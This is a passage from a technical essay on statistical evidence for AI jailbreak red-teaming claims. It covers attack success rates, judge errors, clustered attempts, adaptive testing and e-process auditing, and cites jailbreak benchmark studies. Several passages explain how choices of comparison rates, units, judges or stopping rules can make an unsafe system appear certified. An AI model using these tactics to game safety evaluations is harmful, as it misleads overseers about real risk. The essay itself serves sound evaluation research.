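Priors matter more as the claimed rate gets lower, because testing contributes less. Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for civil aircraft. They show that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a failure-free period gives only an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. The observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it would survive another billion.

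Strong prior beliefs can make up for limited test evidence, but then the conclusion comes mostly from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer's prior must already have given the system a 45.8% chance of lasting that long, so the test added about four percentage points.

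Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Their null hypothesis, like the safe null, is that the system is reliable enough, but this does not shorten the wait because their test ends only when something fails.

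Engineers have tried to avoid the problem by combining several programs written by separate teams. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

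A more practical solution is to design the wider system so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this happened at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the software that shuts down the reactor. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler hardware backup, and later testing supported that figure with high confidence. By the usual calculation, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

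Testing can easily check whether an AI system meets a threshold of 1% per attempt, but it cannot check the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which is a chance of causing a catastrophe below one in ten million per year. That is about one in 88 billion per hour, far stricter than the aircraft requirement.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts can justify a full prior, with a probability for every range of rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that a mathematically convenient distribution adds assumptions that nobody has evidence for, and that these can dominate the conclusion when failures are rare. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, needs only a few stated beliefs, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many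 priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

Bishop and colleagues apply this to an argument they had met in practice, that an expert who is 99% confident that software fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands can safely treat 1 in 1,000 as a certain upper bound. The expert's belief leaves a 1% chance that the failure rate is higher, and in the worst case the software then always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%, which is ten times the supposedly cautious bound. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until a long period without failures supplements the expert's belief.

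Zhao and colleagues extend the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the system has met an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the threshold p₀ that it has to satisfy. If the test finds no failures, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at the goal and everything else just above the threshold. The posterior odds that the rate is below the threshold are then

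[θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With a goal of 0.5% and a threshold of 1%, the second factor for report C is 4.5, the same likelihood ratio as before. The method therefore compares only two rates from the whole range, the two that make the evidence look weakest.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.5% | Confidence in "below 1%" after report B | After report C | Attempts without success needed for 95% |
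|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 33% | 1,021 |
| 50% | 62% | 82% | 585 |
| 90% | 94% | 98% | 149 |

Report A shows how severe the method can be once an attack has succeeded. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the attack success rate meets the goal of 0.5%, and is sure that it is at least 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at 0.1%, the rate in that range at which three successes in 500 attempts are least likely, and confidence that the rate is below 1% falls to 45%. If the assessor cannot rule out a rate of zero, the prior puts the 90% there instead. Three successes are impossible at that rate, so the confidence falls to zero.

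Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend results of this kind in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They argue that a confidence of zero shows how little the assessor's stated beliefs support, and that the remedy is evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect. They also show that specifying a prior only partly can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% probability that software will handle the next 46 correctly. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rates, the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands.

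Salako and Muhammad warn that conservatism is "relative, not absolute", since the least favourable prior for one claim may be lenient for another. The guarantee also depends on the model of the test, and they cite work showing that small departures from independence can change the results substantially. They add that for extremely low failure rates, even this method needs prior beliefs strong enough to heavily influence the result.

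Staged deployment lets developers collect more evidence while limiting the harm if the prior was wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which conservative predictions about a limited future period determine how widely a self-driving system may operate. Safe operation in one stage then strengthens the prediction for the next. An AI developer could expand access to a model in the same way, but only if it could detect successful attacks on the deployed model.

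### Whether the choice of null disappears

Likelihood ratios remove one problem with the safe null. Zero successes in 10 attempts favour an attack success rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of only 1.05, so a developer cannot present such a small test as a pass.

The tester still has to choose which two rates to compare. The developer with report C could compare 1% with 0.1% instead of 0.5% and announce a factor of 15 instead of 4.5. The developer could also call 1% acceptable and 2% elevated, which gives a factor of 21 in favour of "acceptable", although a system at 1% does not satisfy the claim. The arithmetic would be correct in both cases, so a reader has to check that the two rates match the claim.

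A full Bayesian analysis avoids the comparison of two rates but needs a prior, and a generous prior can have much the same effect as the safe null. The optimist who accepted report B was nearly convinced before the test and needed little evidence from it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant to illustrate that strong prior confidence can be wrong even after expensive checks. Conservative Bayesian inference limits the effect of misplaced confidence by using the least favourable prior, which puts the burden of proof back on the developer, as the unsafe null does.

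The burden of proof also depends on how the posterior is used. With the even prior, report A gives a 74% probability that the rate is below 1%. A regulator who approves a system only when that probability reaches 95% would reject this one. A regulator who blocks a system only when the probability of a rate of 1% or more reaches 95% would approve it. Kaur derives the evidence required from the prior odds and the relative harm of wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting a system, so the choice at least rests on stated reasons.

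## What counts as one attempt and one success

The p-values, bounds and probabilities for reports A, B and C are all calculated from the number of attempts and the number of successes, and both counts depend on definitions. A red team that sends one prompt to a system five times can count five attempts or one, and the judge's criteria determine which responses are successes. A bound applies only to the success rate as the red team defined it, so "below 1%" can be true under one definition and false under another for the same system.

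### Responses, prompts and campaigns

Suppose that three red teamers produced report C. Each wrote 20 prompts and sent every prompt five times, so together they collected 300 responses to 60 prompts. They could count their zero-success result in three ways:

| Unit | What counts as a success | Report C | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | The response is forbidden | 0 in 300 | 0.99% |
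| Prompt (best of five) | At least one of five responses is forbidden | 0 in 60 | 4.9% |
| Campaign | One red teamer gets at least one forbidden response in 100 | 0 in 3 | 63% |

Each bound is correct for its own rate if the trials in that row are independent. This assumption is weakest for responses, because a system that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. A developer who doubts that responses are independent can also use 4.9% as a cautious bound on the per-response rate, since a single response can't succeed more often than the best of five responses.

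Kaur argues that what counts as one trial should depend on how the red team worked. If the team used a fixed list of prompts, each prompt is one trial. If an expert sends 100 probes and adapts each one to the last response, the whole campaign is one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information shared between the two. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting the probes as separate trials.

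When some attacks succeed, the choice of unit also changes the observed success rate. If report A's 500 attempts were 100 prompts sent five times each, its three successful responses could have come from one prompt or from three. The success rate per response is 0.6% in both cases, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once is 1% if the responses came from one prompt and 3% if they came from three.

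The gap between per-response and per-request success rates can be much larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, the judge that found the fewest successes found at least one for 25 of the 50 requests. Those successes could have been as few as 25 of the 5,000 responses, so a per-response rate of 0.5% is compatible with half of the requests succeeding at least once.

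The model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, shows how one disclosure can involve two rates, one per prompt and one per response. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that four of 328 held-out prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses but counted successes by prompt.

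A claim about deployment would normally concern the per-response rate, because users receive responses. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate this rate, because Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four counted prompts produced between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses, so the observed rate could have been above or below 1%. Anthropic also noted that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

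### When a rate can be compared with a threshold

In a position paper at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities would be worth comparing if the evaluator knew them exactly. Measurement validity requires that the observed success rates accurately measure those probabilities. A larger sample can't fix a failure of either condition, because the problem is bias rather than chance.

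Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to define the underlying probability by specifying the true criterion for success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The red team's judge and prompt list only approximate the first two. The paper also notes that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because the usual figure is the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked.

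One of their examples of incoherence is a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method generated 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the other submitted a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the comparison can't show which method is more effective.

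Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of such a gap comes from the number of tries. They ran two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random, because the successes were spread over more prompts.

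The same effect matters at a threshold of 1%. If one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, the success rate is 1% both per response and for the best of 49 responses. If every prompt works 1% of the time, the rate is still 1% per response but 39% for the best of 49. An evaluator can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how successes are distributed over the prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" to mean either the share of goals that at least one version of an attack achieves or the success rate of the single best version. If two versions each achieve a different half of the goals, the attack scores 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

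Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the test protocol reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another small open-weight model. The first attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, and the second on 32% with one response each. When both could use at most five responses per request, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The new protocol also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

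The choice of prompts can make a measured success rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks, in which models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any attack. They compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. Counting answers to acceptable prompts as successes makes a model look less safe than it is. Padding the set with requests that every model refuses has the opposite effect and would make it easier to claim a rate below 1%.

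How testers obtain prompts can also change the conclusion about a safeguard. Earlier evaluations with fixed test sets found that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it safer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that models given such instructions were not significantly harder to red-team than plain ones.

These conditions also apply to a claim about one system and one threshold. In an appendix, Chouldechova and colleagues count checking a measurement against a particular value as a comparison, and give the assessment of a newborn's condition as an example. The attack success rate and the 1% threshold must therefore refer to the same unit, kinds of request and criterion for success. If a safety case derives its 1% limit from the harm a single response could do, a best-of-five rate doesn't test that limit directly.

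A threshold claim is also more vulnerable to some errors than a ranking is, because errors that affect two systems equally can leave their order unchanged. Suppose two systems have true attack success rates of 1.5% and 3%, and the judge misses half of all successes for both. The measured rates are 0.75% and 1.5%, so the ranking is still correct, but the safer system wrongly appears to be below a 1% threshold.

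### Related attempts

Report C's p-value of 0.049 assumes 300 independent attempts. If the red team instead made ten versions of each of 30 templates, the versions of one template form a family. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly attempts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. It is 0 if outcomes within a family are no more alike than outcomes in different families, and 1 if every family succeeds or fails as a whole.

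Kaur describes the standard correction for families of m attempts each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

effective number of attempts = n / design effect

With ten attempts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Report C's 300 attempts then provide as much information as about 158 independent ones. Zero successes in 158 attempts give a p-value of 0.20 and an upper bound of 1.88%, so report C's data no longer reject the unsafe null. If the families had 25 attempts each, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective number of attempts would be 88, fewer than report B's 100.

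Report C has almost no margin for dependence. With families of ten, a correlation of only 0.002 would raise its p-value above 0.05.

The design effect is an approximation because it describes how much clustering increases the variance of the observed share, while the p-value of a zero-success result depends on the probability of seeing no successes. Much of the extra variance comes from the occasional family in which many attempts succeed, and the size of that variance doesn't determine how often every family fails. The exact bound also assumes a whole number of independent attempts, while an effective number such as 157.9 only expresses the information lost to clustering.

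Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the families directly. Each family has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and the attempts within a family are independent once that rate is fixed. The wider the spread of rates, the higher the correlation. The probability that a family of m attempts has no success is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

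where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. At a rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. A family of ten then has no success 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.4% for ten independent attempts. Thirty families all fail with probability 0.932³⁰, or about 0.12.

| Model for report C | p-value, unsafe null | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent attempts | 0.049 | 0.99% |
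| Beta-binomial, 30 families of ten, ρ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.42% |
| Design effect, 158 effective attempts | 0.20 | 1.88% |

These figures are not published results. They show that the design effect overstates how much report C is weakened, although both corrections lead to the same conclusion.

The beta-binomial model assumes that success rates vary between families in a particular way. If one family in ten instead succeeds or fails as a block and attempts in the other nine are independent, the correlation is still 0.1, but the p-value is 0.065. A tester who reports a correlation therefore also needs to name the model.

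A red team with no successes has to take the correlation from tests of a weaker system or assume a cautious upper limit. It can also reduce the correlation's effect by writing more templates. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, a claim of "below 1%" requires 43 families of ten attempts each, or 430 attempts without a success. If every attempt came from its own independent family, 299 would be enough.

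### How much judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. The simplest judge searched each answer for phrases from a list of refusals and counted a success if it found none. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, given published instructions for rating whether an answer refused the request and how specific and convincing it was.

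| Judge | Average over eight attacks | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68.3% | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Language model with instructions | 26.8% | 2.7% | 37.3% |

Attack 1 ranked first among the eight under the refusal-phrase judge and last under the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses to it and found that in 31 the attacked model had only restated the request, which avoids every refusal phrase but provides no help. For attack 2, the classifier found no successes and the language model found 56 in 150, so no judge is simply stricter than another.

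The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the judges may define success differently. Finding out would require comparing their judgments with independent labels for the same responses, which the study did not have. The study also covers only small models and a single run, and some attacks used Qwen3-30B to build their prompts. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, but a gap between 96% and 2.7% is far too large for sampling error to explain. Part of the gap may come from how each procedure selected among several responses.

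The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

### Correcting for the judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it detects. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that together they determine the rate an evaluator will observe on average:

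observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

The observed attack success rate depends on the kinds of errors the judge makes as well as its overall accuracy. In one example, attacks succeed half of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the expected observed rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each.

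Missed successes make an AI system look safer than it is. If report C's judge detects 80% of successes and never reports a false one, the observed rate is 0.8 × p. The upper bound of 0.99% applies to the observed rate, so the bound on p is 0.99%/0.8, or about 1.24%. Report C then doesn't support the claim that p is below 1%, and the red team would need 373 attempts without a detected success instead of 299. Report C supports the claim only if the judge detects at least 99.4% of successes.

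False positives weaken the safety claim by inflating the measured attack success rate. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, an unbreakable system would appear to have an attack success rate of 1%. The inflation is greater when the red team counts the best of several responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 responses per request and independent errors, the same judge would report a success for about 39.5% of requests even if no attack ever worked.

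A developer might therefore want to subtract the false positives. Suppose report A's judge detects every success but wrongly flagged six of 1,000 harmless responses in an earlier check. Subtracting this 0.6% false-positive rate would lower report A's bound from 1.54% to about 0.95%, which is low enough to support the claim. But 0.6% is only an estimate, with a 95% lower bound of 0.26%. Subtracting 0.26% instead gives a bound of about 1.29%, which is too high to support the claim.

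It would be simpler for people to read only the three responses that the judge flagged. If all three were false positives, report A would have zero successes in 500 attempts and an upper bound of 0.60%. Missed successes are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the 497 unflagged responses. Reviewing only the flagged responses can therefore lower the success count but never raise it, which favours the developer's claim.

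The judge's sensitivity is also an estimate, so the bound has to account for its uncertainty. Suppose evaluators gave report C's judge 100 responses known to be successes and it detected 80. One cautious method splits the 5% error level equally between the attack test and the judge's test. At the resulting 97.5% confidence level, report C's bound on the observed rate is 1.22% and the judge's sensitivity is at least 70.8%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a bound on p of 1.73%, compared with 1.24% if the evaluators knew the sensitivity was exactly 80%.

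Even a perfect score on a small check leaves the judge's sensitivity uncertain. If the judge detected all ten known successes, its sensitivity could still be as low as 69%, and at that sensitivity report C's bound would be 1.77%.

Evaluators also can't assume that error rates measured on one system hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. They cite a finding that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error the judges rarely made with other models. Measuring a judge's performance is hardest for the systems with the strongest safety claims, because attacks on them almost never succeed and so provide few real successes for checking the judge. Evaluators could collect successes from the same model with its safeguards switched off, but they would then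 be assuming that the judge detects the rare successes that get past the safeguards just as reliably.

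## Testing when the red team adapts

Red teamers rarely follow a fixed plan. They abandon approaches that fail, develop the ones that seem promising, and stop when they have found enough or run out of time. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it breaks two assumptions behind the p-values and bounds for reports A, B and C: that the team chose the number of attempts in advance, and that earlier results did not affect later attempts' chances of success.

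### What adaptation does to the count

Imagine a system that receives ten kinds of harmful request equally often. Nine kinds never succeed and the tenth succeeds 10% of the time, so the attack success rate is exactly 1% and the claim "below 1%" is false. Three red teams make 500 attempts each:

| How the team spends its attempts | Expected successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on each kind | 5 | 1% |
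| 10 on each kind, then 400 more on the weak kind | 41 | 8.2% |
| 50 on each kind, but it leaves a kind after one success | At most 1 | At most 0.2% |

Only the team that spreads its attempts evenly gets a share of successful attempts that estimates the attack success rate. The team that concentrates on the weak kind gets a share eight times too high. The team that moves on after one success can never record more than one. This is reasonable if its job is to list as many weaknesses as possible, but one success in 500 attempts is few enough to reject the unsafe null. This team would therefore certify the system every time, although the 500-attempt test should do so only 4.0% of the time. It would still certify the system if the tenth kind of request always worked.

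An evaluator who knows the probability of choosing each input can correct for uneven sampling by giving less weight to the inputs they were more likely to pick. Researchers do this in active testing, where they choose which test inputs to label so that they learn more from a small number of labels. *Active Testing* (2021) reports that without a correction, the method clearly overestimated a model's error. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of correction.

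For example, suppose 10% of the prompts in a pool look suspicious and succeed 5% of the time, while the rest succeed 0.5% of the time. The average is 0.95%. An evaluator who takes half of the sample from the suspicious prompts will see about 2.75% succeed. Weighting the suspicious results by 0.2 and the others by 1.8 brings the estimate back to 0.95%. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) makes such estimates more precise by adding easily obtained predictions of the results. But a red teamer who follows a hunch can't say how likely that choice was, so the evaluator can't calculate the weights.

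Stopping early is a separate problem. Suppose a team samples exactly as real attackers do, but recalculates the p-value after every attempt and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or less. A system at exactly 1% then has several chances to pass:

| Attempts | Most successes that pass | Chance of having passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

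The chance of a false rejection keeps rising as the team continues. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that under most typical conditions, someone who keeps checking is certain to reject a true null eventually, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". A ban on the practice would be hard to enforce because published articles rarely mention it. It is also common outside AI. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), companies watch online experiments continuously, and researchers sometimes add participants when a result is almost significant.

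### The model's null and the auditor's null

An adaptive test that can't estimate an average rate needs a different hypothesis. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose two. In each round, the tester, whom they call an auditor, picks a group of inputs, draws one at random from it and scores the system's response, for instance as right or wrong. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q.

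- The model's null: no failure mode exists, so the system scores at least q on every group of size ε or more.
- The auditor's null: the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m rounds. More exactly, from some round no later than m onwards, the system scores below q on every group the auditor picks.

Like the safe null, the model's null assumes that the system is acceptable, but it requires this on every large group, not only on average. The auditor's null assumes a fault, as the unsafe null does, but it concerns one auditor's strategy.

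The two nulls are not opposites, as the possible cases show:

| System | Auditor | Model's null | Auditor's null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no failure mode | Any | True | False |
| Has a failure mode | Finds it within the budget and keeps testing it | False | True |
| Has a failure mode | Misses it | False | False |

They cannot both be true, because an auditor who has settled on a failing group has found a failure mode. But both are false when a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it, as when a red team never thinks to translate its requests.

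Zhou and colleagues' first theorem shows that this last case disappears if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent. This means that, whenever a failure mode exists, the system's scores on the groups the auditor picks eventually settle below q. With such a strategy, as the budget grows without limit, exactly one of the two nulls is true, and passing the audit would show that the system has no failure mode. Zhou and colleagues say that an auditor can meet the condition by sampling at random and training a suitable model to predict where the system does badly. Multi-armed bandit methods, which balance trying new options against returning to promising ones, can also meet it.

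The theorem doesn't give the budget needed for a particular system. An auditor whose strategy would eventually find every fault could still miss one in the first 40 rounds.

### A bet against the null

Zhou and colleagues test these hypotheses with e-processes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and it stays valid no matter when testing stops. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as a gambler's winnings. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null before each attempt, using anything learned so far. The outcome multiplies the stake by a factor. The tester can choose any bet as long as this factor is never negative and would average no more than 1 if the null were true.

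An e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers, each calculated from the data so far. If the null is true, the expected value of the number reached when the tester stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule, provided that the rule doesn't depend on future results.

If the null is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The proof takes five steps:

1. If the null is true, no bet raises the expected stake, whatever happened earlier. After any number of attempts N, the expected stake is therefore at most 1.
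2. Let the tester stop betting once the stake reaches 20. Not betting multiplies the stake by 1, which the rules allow, so the expected stake is still at most 1.
3. Let r be the probability that the stake reaches 20 within N attempts. In those cases the tester finishes with at least 20, and in all others with at least zero. The expected stake is therefore at least 20r.
4. Since 20r can't be more than 1, r is at most 1/20, or 5%.
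5. This is true however large N is, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%.

The same argument works for any error level α with a stake of 1/α. The result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning all the casino's money. The third step relies on the stake never being negative, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the bet after every loss and almost certainly come out ahead.

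A tester who uses an e-process can therefore check the results after every attempt and stop at any point. Reviewers don't need to know the stopping rule, though they would need it to calculate severity. But they need to know that the tester placed each bet before seeing its outcome, since anyone can pick winning bets afterwards.

### Three successes in a row

A simple example shows how quickly such a bet can pay off. The null hypothesis is that the system resists at least 90% of attempts in every large group of inputs, and the auditor bets that it resists only 70% of attempts in the groups under attack. Each outcome multiplies the stake by its probability under the bet divided by its probability at the threshold:

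- A successful attack multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10 = 3.
- A resisted attack multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 = 0.78.

If the system resists exactly 90% of attempts, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1 before rounding, so the bet is fair. If the system resists more, the auditor loses money on average. Three successes in a row raise the stake to 27, which is enough to reject the null. A more typical run might look like this:

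| Attempt | Outcome | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resisted | 0.78 |
| 2 | Succeeded | 2.33 |
| 3 | Resisted | 1.81 |
| 4 | Succeeded | 5.44 |
| 5 | Succeeded | 16.3 |
| 6 | Succeeded | 49 |

The auditor may switch to a different group after any attempt, because the null covers every large group. If the null is true, no choice of group makes the bet favourable. If the null were only about the system's average, an auditor could make money even when it was true, by attacking only the inputs on which the system is worse than average.

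A low stake is not evidence that the null is true, and treating it as evidence of safety would be another case of the fallacy of non-rejection. Chugg and colleagues point out that a tester who risks nothing keeps a stake of 1 however false the null is. An auditor whose stake has fallen to 0.1 may have bet badly or attacked the wrong groups. A safety claim therefore needs a separate bet in the other direction.

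### Betting against the unsafe null

To support the claim that the attack success rate is below 1%, the tester bets against the unsafe null. The stake now grows when attacks fail. If the tester bets on a rate of 0.5%, each failed attack multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each success halves it. If the tester bets on a rate of zero, each failure multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, or about 1.010, but one success reduces it to zero, and the tester can't recover.

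The tester can also split the stake between the two bets, because the average of two e-processes is itself an e-process. The table gives the number of attempts needed to reach 20, by the report's own arithmetic:

| Bet | No success | One success |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 299 | Never |
| Half on zero, half on 0.5% | 352 | 871 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 734 |
| Exact test with a fixed number of attempts | 299 | 473 |

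The bet on zero needs the same number of attempts as the exact test, but it suits only a developer who is sure that no attack will work. The other bets allow for a success but require more attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test that also tracks a likelihood ratio, but it uses a stopping rule fixed in advance.

The stakes for the three reports are the likelihood ratios calculated earlier. With a bet on 0.5%, none reaches 20, and the highest is report C's 4.5. With a bet on zero, report C reaches 20.4, but this counts only if the developer chose that bet before the test began.

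Testers can combine e-processes from successive tests by multiplying them, even if the result of one test led them to run the next. *Safe Testing* (2019) calls this optional continuation. If a developer with report C commissioned another 300 attempts because the first batch looked promising, and those failed too, the bet on 0.5% would give 4.53 × 4.53, or about 20.5. Testers cannot pick the best of several results. Chugg and colleagues warn that a separate valid e-value at each sample size does not necessarily make an e-process, because a tester could stop at whichever value was largest.

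A threshold of 20 is often stricter than necessary because the proof ignores any amount by which the stake overshoots 20 and any money left if the stake never reaches it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who limits the number of attempts in advance can use a lower threshold and still stop early. With a bet on 0.5% and a limit of 600 attempts, a threshold of 6.2 keeps the probability of false certification just under 5%, by the binomial formula. The tester can then certify after 363 attempts without a success instead of 595, but may lose the 5% guarantee by continuing past attempt 600.

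Even with a threshold of 20, a sequential test can save attempts. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes simulations of tests that distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. A test that stopped when the stake reached 20 or fell to 0.05 needed on average about half as many tosses as a fixed-sample test.

None of these bets solves the problem of biased sampling. The 5% limit on false certification holds only if every attempt on an unsafe system has at least a 1% chance of success, given the results of earlier attempts. A red team that chooses weak attacks violates this condition. For the team that never translated its requests, a bet on zero would reach 20 after 299 attempts, and the faulty system would pass.

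### Testing both nulls

Zhou and colleagues run one bet against each null. The bet against the model's null starts in the first round and grows when the system fails. The bet against the auditor's null starts only in round m, when the auditor has used up the budget, and grows when the system does well.

Their second theorem explains the wait by showing that, before round m, any test of the auditor's null that limits false rejections to 5% has a power of at most 5%. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. Suppose two auditors pick the same groups and get the same results in every round before m. From round m, one picks only failing groups, which makes that auditor's null true, while the other picks groups on which the system does well, which makes that auditor's null false. A test that uses only the earlier rounds has the same data for both auditors,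 so it must reject equally often for both. It can reject at most 5% of the time for the first auditor, whose null is true, so the same limit applies to the second.

The audit ends when either stake passes 20. If the bet against the model's null wins, the auditor has detected a failure mode, and if the bet against the auditor's null wins, the system has passed. Zhou and colleagues' third theorem bounds the whole procedure's chance of wrongly rejecting a true null at 5%. Running two tests would normally require a correction, but none is needed here because at most one of the nulls can be true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected.

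This guarantee has two limits. If the system is faulty and the auditor misses the fault, both nulls are false and either verdict counts as correct, including "passed". Rejecting the auditor's null shows only that the system scores q or higher on at least one group picked from round m onwards, because the null is that it scores below q on all of them. A stake of 20 usually reflects good scores in many rounds, but the 5% error limit applies only to the claim about at least one group.

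### Planted faults in a science test

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They simulated the system's answers by giving each combination of subject and level of difficulty a probability of a correct answer. This let them plant faults of known size in chemistry:

| Planted fault | Accuracy in chemistry |
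|---|---|
| Large | 25% to 40% |
| Medium | 50% to 75% |
| Small | 60% to 77% |
| None | 92% to 96% |

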